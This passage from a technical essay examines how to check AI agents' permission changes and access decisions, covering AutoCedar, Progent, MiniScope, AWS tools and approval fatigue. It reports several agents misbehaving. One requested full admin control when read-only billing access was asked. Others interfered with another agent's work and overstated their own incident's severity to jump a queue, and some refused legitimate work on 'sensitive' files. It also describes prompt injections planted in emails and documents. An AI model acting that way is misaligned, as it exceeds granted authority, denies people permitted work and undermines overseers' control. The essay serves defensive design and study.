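3. Compute which requests the edit newly allows.
4. Compare the edited policy with the organization's ceilings and floors.
5. Show the new access to a person in plain words.
6. Apply the edit or reject it.

### One change from advice to decision

Suppose Dana asks to see her own pay, and the invented firm's agent drafts the fix described earlier, which lets all staff read the payroll file. The firm has a ceiling on who may read pay information, which allows only people with the payroll role and the person the information is about. It also has a floor, which requires that payroll staff can always read all of it. The checker rejects the first draft because it would let staff read each other's pay, which the ceiling forbids. The agent's second draft passes because it meets both requirements.

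| Step | First draft | Second draft | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize | The advice affects a role | The advice affects a role | a model, or a program that intercepts edits |
| Make exact | Staff may read the payroll file | Each person has a separate pay record, and staff may read their own | a model |
| Compute | Marek and Dana can read everyone's pay | Marek and Dana can each read their own pay | the checker |
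| Compare | Breaks the ceiling | Respects the ceiling and the floor | the checker |
| Show | – | "Marek can read his own pay record. Dana can read her own pay record." | a program that fills in a template |
| Decide | The program returns the draft to the agent | A manager approves, and the program applies the edit | a person and a program |

The second draft still gives Marek access that nobody requested. It stays within the ceiling, so a program that checked only the ceiling would have applied it without anyone noticing. The manager may well want all staff to see their own pay, but under step 5 that has to be an explicit decision.

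The checker can compare the two policies only if both refer to the same resources. Before it checks the second draft, someone has to restate the old policy in terms of separate pay records, which only Ines could read or write. An error in that restatement would make the comparison wrong.

Step 2 is also risky because the model that drafts the edit may have read text written by an attacker. *Trident* (2026), a design for agents that handle untrusted email and web pages, has a separate model draft the edit from the user's instruction, the tool definitions, the policies written so far and a root policy from the administrator. This model never sees the emails or the proposals of the model that plans the work. The new rule takes effect only after the user requests the change, a program checks the draft and the user confirms it. The root policy limits the user as well as the agent, so even a careless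 confirmation can't let a call exceed it. Computer-checked proofs show that this limit holds even if the models misbehave, but they assume that the administrator's policy is right.

Step 5 can use a model too, if the list of new requests is too long to read. Models sometimes misdescribe access, as the tests of PolicySummarizer showed, so the reviewer should also be able to see the exact requests.

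An edit may be applied some time after it is approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 fixed security advisories from three products. In 12, the effects went beyond what someone had approved, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. The program that applies an edit should therefore tie the approval to that exact edit and repeat the comparison against the current policy. The paper proposes approvals that expire, work only once and cover only the exact effect approved.

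### Building limits from small statements

Step 4 needs ceilings and floors, which few organizations have written down. AutoCedar builds them from an ordinary requirements document before a model writes any policy. Vatsa and colleagues designed it so that a reviewer judges one short statement at a time rather than the ceilings and floors directly.

Their worked example is the musician who shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, fans may stream a track once it is released, and the app denies everything else. A model proposes these items, and a reviewer approves or rejects each:

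- **Schema atoms** declare the vocabulary, such as the fact that each track belongs to an album and each album to a band.
- **An intent map** records which requests each sentence affects and how the sentences combine. It treats band membership and being the producer as two separate ways to get a download, with the embargo restricting both.
- **Condition atoms** each express one sentence in Cedar, such as "the user is the producer".

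The vocabulary needs careful review. If the schema labeled some users "band member" without recording which band, members of any band could download this album. Later checks could not detect the mistake, because they would use the same label.

A program then calculates the limits. Let B mean that the user belongs to the album's band, R that the user is the producer, and E that the track is under embargo. The floors for downloading are

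B ∧ ¬E and R ∧ ¬E,

and the ceiling is

(B ∧ ¬E) ∨ (R ∧ ¬E).

Here the ceiling contains exactly the requests in the two floors, because the musician denied everything else. If she hadn't said whether her list was complete, AutoCedar would have sent the question to the reviewer. If the list were incomplete, only the embargo would become a ceiling, and the policy could allow or deny the requests between the floors and that ceiling.

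Now the model writes the policy, and Cedar's tools check it against the limits. When a check fails, AutoCedar sends the model a "repair packet" with the name of the failed check, a counterexample if there is one, and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. To demonstrate this, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy. The checker returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and the packet included an instruction to tighten the policy's conditions. In a real run on requirements for a conference system, the first draft stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. The model received an instruction to loosen the policy, and its next draft passed all 79 checks.

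The model can't change the limits to make its policy pass. If it finds no passing policy within its budget of attempts (20 by default), AutoCedar returns none.

### How well AutoCedar works

AutoCedar produced a policy that met every limit in all 221 CedarBench tasks, whether it used GPT-5.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, at an average cost of less than five cents per task. The benchmark supplied the vocabulary and the limits, so this result shows that the model could satisfy a given target. It does not show that AutoCedar could work out what an organization wanted.

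The repair packets made some difference. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 85 with a single attempt from the requirement and vocabulary, on 94 when it could keep revising in response to the checker's ordinary output, and on all 100 with repair packets.

The earlier 66% score for direct generation came from a test that was harder for AutoCedar because it had to construct the limits itself. With the same model and vocabulary, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 of 200 cases (89%), compared with 132 for direct generation. However, AutoCedar uses more model calls, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain a model could have achieved by checking its own work for longer.

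Three of AutoCedar's mismatches were runs that didn't finish. The other 19 came from the faulty limits mentioned earlier. In 17 of those, a floor required access that the reference denies, so about 9% of the 197 finished policies allowed something they shouldn't have, even though they were proved to meet their limits.

The repair loop probably contributed little to the 178 matches. Vatsa and colleagues point out that when AutoCedar calculates the limits itself, joining the floors gives a policy that passes every check. A conventional program could do that without a model. The loop matters for targets like those in CedarBench, which may also require the policy to allow at least one of several requests, without specifying which one. For an organization that starts from its own documents, the difficult part is getting the small statements right.

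AutoCedar's lead was larger on the three collections of real requirements, where neither method received a vocabulary. Unlike the earlier scores for direct generation, this table counts a request as wrong if the generated vocabulary couldn't express it:

| Requirements | Requests | Right with AutoCedar | Right with direct generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration | 67 | 58 (87%) | 42 (63%) |
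| Conference management | 41 | 31 (76%) | 16 (39%) |
| Health records | 208 | 179 (86%) | 51 (25%) |
| Total | 316 | 268 (85%) | 109 (34%) |

AutoCedar decided only two requests wrongly. Its other 46 failures were requests that couldn't be expressed in its vocabulary, in some cases because the source sentences described workflow more than access.

None of these results shows how well people review the small statements. A model reviewed them in the musician example, and CedarBench needed no review of the limits. In a separate study, 14 people compared finished policies without knowing which system had written them, and they preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human review.

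### Repairing cloud policies and writing rules for the home

An administrator who has no written requirements may still have a list of requests that the policy wrongly allows or denies. *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) starts from such a list. An SMT solver finds which statements in an AWS policy cause each wrong decision, a language model rewrites the policy, and the solver checks the new version against the list. The process repeats up to five times.

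The CloudFix evaluation used 282 faulty policies from an AWS user forum. With ten listed requests per policy, CloudFix repaired 84.0% completely, compared with 48.2% when the model wasn't told which statements were at fault. With 30 requests the figures were 54.3% and 22.3%, and with 50 they were 2.5% and zero. The models had only three to eight billion parameters, so current large models may handle long lists much better.

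More importantly, CloudFix's solver checks only the listed requests. A repaired policy could decide all ten correctly and still allow access to a folder that isn't on the list. Hall and colleagues tested some repairs on unlisted requests with similar resource names, and the repaired policies decided 84.9% of those requests correctly. Partial repairs sometimes dropped a restriction on network addresses or left out a prohibition, and either error can widen access. A ceiling would also cover unlisted requests.

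*Say What You Mean* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes LACE, a system that lets smart-home residents state rules such as when children may watch television. A model turns each rule into structured form, a program turns the result back into a sentence, and a language model judges whether that sentence means the same as the original rule. An SMT solver then looks for conflicts, such as when one rule allows an action, another forbids it, and both can apply at once. Between 96% and 99% of the rules were correct before these checks, and 100% were correct after them. The solver can prove that two rules conflict, but the check on meaning relies on a model's judgment.

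### What deployed tools offer

AWS customers can already run the comparison in step 3. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes three checks:

| Check | What it finds out |
|---|---|
| No new access | whether an updated policy allows anything the existing one doesn't |
| Access not granted | whether a policy allows access that the customer has specified as off limits |
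| No public access | whether a resource's policy can open it to the public |

When an administrator chooses "Check for new access" in the AWS policy editor, the editor highlights any statement that grants new access. The check is optional, and AWS charges for each one.

The same check can limit the permissions a new policy grants. AWS publishes sample reference policies that customers can submit in place of the existing policy, and the check returns FAIL if the new policy exceeds the reference. AWS also shows how to run the checks automatically whenever a developer proposes a change to a shared set of files. In one of its examples, the check for specified access returns FAIL because the policy would let its holder stop and delete activity logs. An automatic check suits an agent's proposals better than a button in an editor because nobody has to remember to use it.

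AWS offers a gateway that blocks each of an agent's tool calls unless a policy allows it. These policies have been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An administrator can describe a rule in English, and a model drafts it in Cedar. Software then checks that the draft refers to real tools and looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. When the administrator attaches the policies to a gateway, the software analyzes them together and rejects them if it detects an error. Customers can also use a log-only mode to record which calls a policy would allow or block before they enforce it.

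These automatic checks detect general signs of error. A rule that let every contractor read payroll could pass them all, because it would be neither empty nor unlimited. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) similarly pairs a model that writes Cedar with automated critics. Vatsa and colleagues say AutoCedar differs from both systems because it checks a policy against a reviewed target for each requirement.

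The open-source Cedar analysis described earlier can also compare an agent's old and new policies. In AWS's example, customers get a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An edit limits this exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new exception excludes fewer orders, though the added condition makes it look stricter, so a customer who orders 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The tool reports that the discount rule is "more permissive" and that the refund rule in the same policy is equivalent to the old one.

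On December 1, 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, which turns plain-language rules into limits on agents. Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026) reports that AWS promotes it as a way to prove that agents will never overstep their boundaries. Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026) adds that it looks for combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. After deployment, Greenlight also proposes new rules when it meets new situations, and the customer's team compares and approves them, according to CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Those proposals need the same scrutiny as an agent's advice, since a new rule can widen access.

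### When the limit itself is wrong

A checker proves that a policy agrees with a stated limit. If the firm's limit lets all managers read payroll when only Ines should, the checker will approve a policy that lets them. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, makes the same point about Greenlight when he says that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. He adds that many companies' rules exist only in folders, in the heads of a few longtime employees, or as unrecorded exceptions.

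A good procedure can bring out some of these unstated rules. AutoCedar's question about whether a list is complete does this directly. Counterexamples help too, because a manager who never thought to forbid Marek from reading Dana's pay will probably object when they see that request. The list in step 5 includes all new access, even access that the limits permit, so people may notice a faulty limit. However, it doesn't reveal mistakes already in the old policy.

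Written limits also make a mistake easier to correct. AutoCedar links each statement to its source sentence. If the musician decides that "the producer" means only the producer of this album, the reviewer rechecks only that statement, and the others stay approved. AutoCedar then recalculates the limits and writes a new policy to meet them.

These replies only partly answer the objection. AutoCedar doesn't check actions that the requirements never mention, so its checks would not reject a rule that let fans delete tracks. Some instructions also can't be written as exact limits. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the CBINEWS report, notes that a finance department can set a maximum refund, but an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers needs a person to interpret it.

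A model reviewing the output of a similar model may repeat the same misreading. If three rounds of objections don't resolve a dispute over the intent map, AutoCedar brings in a reviewer from a different model family. If the reviewer is a person, the run instead stops and reports the open objections. Neither arrangement helps when the first reviewer doesn't notice the error.

### Changes that never reach the checker

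Comparing policy texts misses the two changes described earlier, in which Dana joins the analysts and someone moves a salary spreadsheet. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* has this limitation because it takes an existing policy and an updated one but no membership lists or file locations.

An organization can deal with both by including its records in the comparison, as in the earlier definition with policy P and records S. When someone asks to add Dana to a group, a program computes what she could do before and after the change. When someone asks to move a file, the program computes who could open the file in each location. Its answers depend on the records being accurate, and the organization has to send these operations through the checker.

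Advice given in conversation is harder to catch. At Meta, a gateway that checks the agent's tool calls could have stopped the forum post only if a rule covered posting, and it would not have analyzed what access would result from following the advice. A model that scans conversations for such advice would catch some cases and miss others.

The check would be better placed in the system that stores the permissions, where it would cover every edit, whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. It would still miss edits to settings that the checker can't represent, which may include the unidentified setting at Meta.

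A checker that examines one request at a time can also miss problems with sequences of actions, such as several payments that are each allowed but together exceed a budget. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* reports that AWS now supports rules that depend on earlier actions in a session, such as a running total or a required approval. Greenlight's solver examines the possible orders of calls.

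When a permission can run out, even a change that only adds access can stop legitimate work. Suppose the firm's agent has one approval for a large payment and one for a small payment, and someone widens the first to cover payments of any size. If the agent makes the small payment first and the system uses the wider approval for it, the remaining approval won't cover the large payment. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) therefore check separately whether a revision is safe and whether existing workflows still succeed. Their method compares which permissions remain under the old and new policies as calls use them up.

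Proofs also depend on assumptions about the surrounding system. According to Greenlight's documentation, as reported by CBINEWS, its analysis relies on tools accurately reporting what they did. The proof wouldn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". The permission check covers only the gateway the customer names, and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach a different one. An organization can block other routes and test its tools, but the checker doesn't do either.

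### Approving without reading

Step 5 is useful only if the reviewer reads what it shows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. That could be reasonable if nearly all the prompts were harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester got a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

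Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to rely on a person's approval alone.

The procedure can reduce the number of approvals. A change that grants nothing new and respects every floor may not need approval, and the program can reject a change that breaks a ceiling before anyone sees it. People then review only changes that add access within the limits. They may also pay more attention to one complete proposal than to many small prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But plans may give people more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully.

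Comparing a permission change with the original request can catch some errors without relying on a reviewer's attention. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked an agent for read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The company's automated, model-based check flagged the mismatch. If the request had first been translated into a rule allowing at most read-only billing access, a policy checker could have proved that the role exceeded it.

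The earlier test of PolicySummarizer's descriptions used only equivalent policies, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would reject a harmful change. An organization could find out by occasionally sending its reviewers a proposal that would grant unwanted access but can't be applied, and recording how many approve it.

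## Whether the model should make the access decision at all

A policy checker examines a change to the rules before it takes effect. A program can also decide each request as it arrives, which raises the question of why a language model should decide any of them. The argument against letting the model decide has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Where someone has written down the rule and recorded the facts, a program can compute whether to allow a request.
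2. Models get a measurable share of these requests wrong.
3. An organization that can compute an answer should use it in place of a judgment.
4. So the model should not make the decision.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines an access decision that is computed by a function. The function takes the proposed action, the agent's identity and limits, and a set of rules, and returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate". Because no model takes part, the same inputs always give the same answer. If the agent's identity has expired or the rules are unavailable, the answer is "deny".

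Models are less reliable than this even when given the rules. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested models that review agents' requests. Three of them allowed between 6 and 17 forbidden actions and wrongly denied between 8 and 15 permitted ones, while a fourth allowed 58 forbidden actions. In one case, a model denied a user access to an expense she had submitted. She had access because the rules count a submitter as an editor and an editor as a viewer, but the model missed this connection, which a program would have followed mechanically.

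Frontier models make such errors too. Zhao and Lin report that GPT 6.2 Astra made a forbidden change or disclosure in 2.0% of the unauthorized cases in DeputyBench and opened a protected record too early in another 5.7%. They selected hard tasks, so the rates in everyday work may be lower.

### What a program would save

Suppose an organization's agents receive 10,000 requests that they should refuse, and the model wrongly approves 2% of them, or 200. If a correct program decides 90% of these requests and the model decides only the remaining 1,000, the number of wrong approvals falls to about 20, assuming the model's errors are spread evenly.

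In general, if n is the number of requests to refuse, e the model's rate of wrong approvals, and s the share of its errors that fall on requests the program doesn't cover, then

wrong grants remaining = n × e × s.

If errors are spread evenly across requests, s is 10%, the same as the uncovered share of requests. But errors may cluster in the uncovered requests, because a missing rule or an unrecorded fact makes a request hard for a model too.

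| Share of errors in the uncovered part | Wrong grants remaining | Model's error rate on the 1,000 uncovered requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2% |
| 50% | 100 | 10% |
| 100% | 200 | 20% |

In the last row the program prevents nothing, although it decides nine requests out of ten correctly.

Errors do cluster in practice. In Zhao and Lin's controlled experiment, every failure came from the 12 tasks that restricted what the agent could read. But eight of those tasks depended on a recorded condition, such as a completed verification, which a program could have checked if someone had written the rule in machine-readable form. The other four involved unneeded personal details or irrelevant records, which are harder to define in advance. Before relying on the 20 in this example, an organization would have to find out which kind of request its own model gets wrong.

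The organization could also refuse every request the program doesn't cover. This would eliminate wrong grants but stop legitimate work. If another 10,000 requests deserved approval and the program covered 90% of those too, the other 1,000 requests would be refused or have to wait for a human decision.

A program can block a model's unauthorized actions, but it can't make the model do work that it declines. This limited the benefit of blocking in the SudoBench tests by Siu and colleagues. Having a program make the access decision therefore prevents wrong grants much better than it prevents wrong refusals.

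### Facts that nobody recorded

The argument applies only when the facts are available to the program. The invented firm's records don't show why Marek is opening his neighbor's file, so no program can compute from them whether he should.

The cause of a request is often missing too. Siu and colleagues point out that an access list isn't enough to determine whether an agent should follow a memo's instructions, because the software would have to track which text led the model to act. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send a report to one approved partner. The agent can use a company directory to identify this partner as Alice. If a document includes an instruction to copy Bob as well, following it would require new access, which the document has no authority to grant. Both pieces of text reach the model in the same way,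 so a program can treat them differently only if it tracks where each came from.

Some access decisions depend on what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Each purchase passes its own check, so the company ends up with two items. A program can prevent this by reserving the single purchase for one agent before either buys anything, which requires a shared record of what the agents have done.

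Where a record exists but changes quickly, a program can check it at the moment an action takes effect, an advantage that better judgment can't give a model. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* tested such a check. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, it blocked 28 writes that the ordinary software carried out without authority. The owner had changed after the model issued its instruction, and the model had no further turn to notice the change.

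*MetaPermit* (2026) proposes a compromise for facts that need interpretation. A model describes each proposed action by choosing values from a fixed vocabulary, and a program applies fixed rules to the description. The model can't invent a rule or make the access decision, and a reviewer can see which description led to each decision. But if the model describes a payroll file as ordinary staff information, the program will apply the wrong rule.

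### Permissions broader than the task

A program that enforces an organization's existing permissions will allow everything those permissions allow, including actions that nobody assigned to the agent. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that company agents typically receive a fixed set of credentials covering every tool their role might need. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it examined limit which tools an agent has but don't by default check whether each use is authorized. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that organizations are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their access controls.

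Permissions rarely match the work each person or agent is assigned, but an organization may record those assignments elsewhere, and a program can enforce them. Kanchi tested this with pairs of agents that each had to resolve one security incident but could also change the other agent's incident. Without a safeguard, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs. A program that checked each action against the written assignment and blocked violations necessarily reduced this to zero.

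A second model acting as a judge also reduced it to zero and blocked nothing legitimate. This is evidence that a model's judgment can work well, although the assignments were unusually clear and the judge mostly checked which incident an action named. The judge also needed 10 to 30 extra model calls per run, while the program needed none. Neither safeguard stopped agents from overstating the severity of their own incidents to move ahead in the queue. Doing so was within their assignment but could delay the other agent.

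### Computing the smallest set of permissions

MiniScope narrows an agent's permissions to suit each task. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, designed it for agents that use services such as Gmail and Slack on a person's behalf. These services group their operations into bundles called scopes, such as "read calendar events". MiniScope works in four steps:

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to use.
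2. A program computes the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
3. The user approves any scope the agent doesn't already have, for one use, for the session or permanently.
4. MiniScope checks each operation against the approved scopes and keeps the user's passwords and access tokens away from the agent.

For step 2, let xᵥ be 1 if the program selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimizes

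Σ cost(v) × xᵥ

while making sure that at least one selected scope covers each operation in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always give the best total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one scope.

Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same job, along with the plan and the full list of scopes. This is a good test of the argument for computed decisions because the model has all the facts and a program can find the best answer. The proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the best answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models found it in 20% to 34%. Most of the proprietary models' errors gave too much access. GPT-5's choices allowed 3% to 12% more operations than necessary on average, so many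 of its errors may have been small. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and a language model wrote the test requests.

MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time a task took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The researchers applied the calculation to real connections between chatbots and other services, and found six that had more access than their stated functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection was advertised as read-only but requested permission for 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and the 50 included changing and deleting email.

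A later paper, *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), questions whether "the smallest set" is always well defined, noting that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Suppose an agent can complete a task with permission to read either the calendar and the contact list or the calendar and the room bookings. Neither set of permissions contains the other, and counting operations doesn't show which information the firm would rather expose. Someone has to make that choice at least once, when setting the costs.

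The access an agent gets can also depend on the plan it proposes. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that analyzes approved records on the company's own computers with one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. MiniScope would find the smallest set of permissions for whichever plan it received, so an agent that proposed the second plan could get more access than the task required. Zhou and Zhang suggest first looking for an adequate plan that fits within the permissions already granted.

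### Rules that a model writes and a program enforces

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restricts both which tools an agent can use and the details of each action. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A model writes the initial rules, which allow only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes rules for those actions. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. No rule allows sending email, so the program that enforces the rules blocks the forwarding.

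Progent uses an SMT solver to compare each proposed set of rules with the current one, applying the test for widening described earlier. If an update allows nothing new, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, it asks for approval. In the tests, 6% of updates needed approval. An organization can also set fixed rules, and model-written rules can't allow anything the fixed rules forbid.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 was already much harder to mislead. Attacks on it succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

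The main results are little help in judging the solver, because the researchers simulated a careless user by having the system approve every widening, so the solver's warnings had no effect. The initial rules, without any updates, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from a model writing narrow rules and a program enforcing them. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every widening, no attacks succeeded.

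The benchmarks also assume that the user is entitled to whatever they ask for, so they don't show whether Progent would stop Dana from using an agent to read the payroll file. A fixed rule could stop Dana if the program had the user's identity.

A low rate of successful attacks doesn't show how much unneeded access remains. *Ajar* (2026) tests five defenses on AgentDojo to see which unneeded actions each allows and which needed ones it blocks. Two defenses left almost the same amount of unneeded access open, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed differed by 37 percentage points between them. The amount left open also varied between runs on identical input, which could not happen if the access decision were fully computed.

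A model writes Progent's rules, so its judgment still affects the outcome. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people also make mistakes when they write them by hand. Rules for one task are shorter than a company's whole policy, which GPT-6 Astra got right only a third of the time in the tests described earlier. Tools such as AutoCedar can catch some errors if a person has approved the limits.

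If a faulty rule covers 300 of the 10,000 forbidden requests in the earlier example, the program will grant all 300, which is worse than the model's 200 scattered errors. But someone can inspect the rule before anyone uses it and fix every later decision with a single correction, which isn't possible with scattered errors.

### The case for judgment

Defenders of model judgment can accept that programs should decide the easy cases but argue that the hard ones matter more. No organization's written rules cover every request. When the rules don't cover one, a program can only refuse it or pass it to a person, and in Anthropic's experiment a model-based check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. On that evidence, removing the model from these decisions could make an organization less safe.

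Models are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra passed 31.8% of DeputyBench's pairs and GPT 6.2 Astra passed 59.8%, while the rate of forbidden changes and disclosures fell from 7.9% to 2.0%. Some of the remaining errors occur when a model skips a check, and a short checklist prevented nearly all of these in the controlled experiment. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to work out in its reasoning, before it answers, what a person may see. This could help when an answer draws on what the model learned in training, because a program then has no file request to intercept.

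These points are a good argument for using judgment where a program has no answer, but a weaker one where a program does. If the model's error rate fell to 0.2%, the 200 wrong grants would become 20, and a program covering 90% of requests would still reduce them to about two. Preventing about 18 wrong grants might no longer justify the work of writing and maintaining rules for a lunch menu, though it probably would for payroll. The organization would also need correct answers to compare with the model's decisions to know that the rate had fallen that far. If a program supplied those answers for the requests it covers, it could make those decisions itself.

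The two approaches can work together if a model's approval can never override a program's refusal. A mistake by the model then can't grant access that the written rules forbid. But a model that can veto requests the program allows will also block legitimate work, as the refusals over "sensitive" files in SudoBench suggest. Instead of vetoing such a request, the model could send it to a person, along with the rule that allows it and its reason for objecting.

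When no rule covers a request, the organization has to weigh the harm of a wrong grant against the harm of delay. It might let a model decide whether a contractor may book a meeting room, since someone can cancel the booking. A person should decide requests to read medical records until the organization has written a rule for them, because nobody can undo a disclosure.
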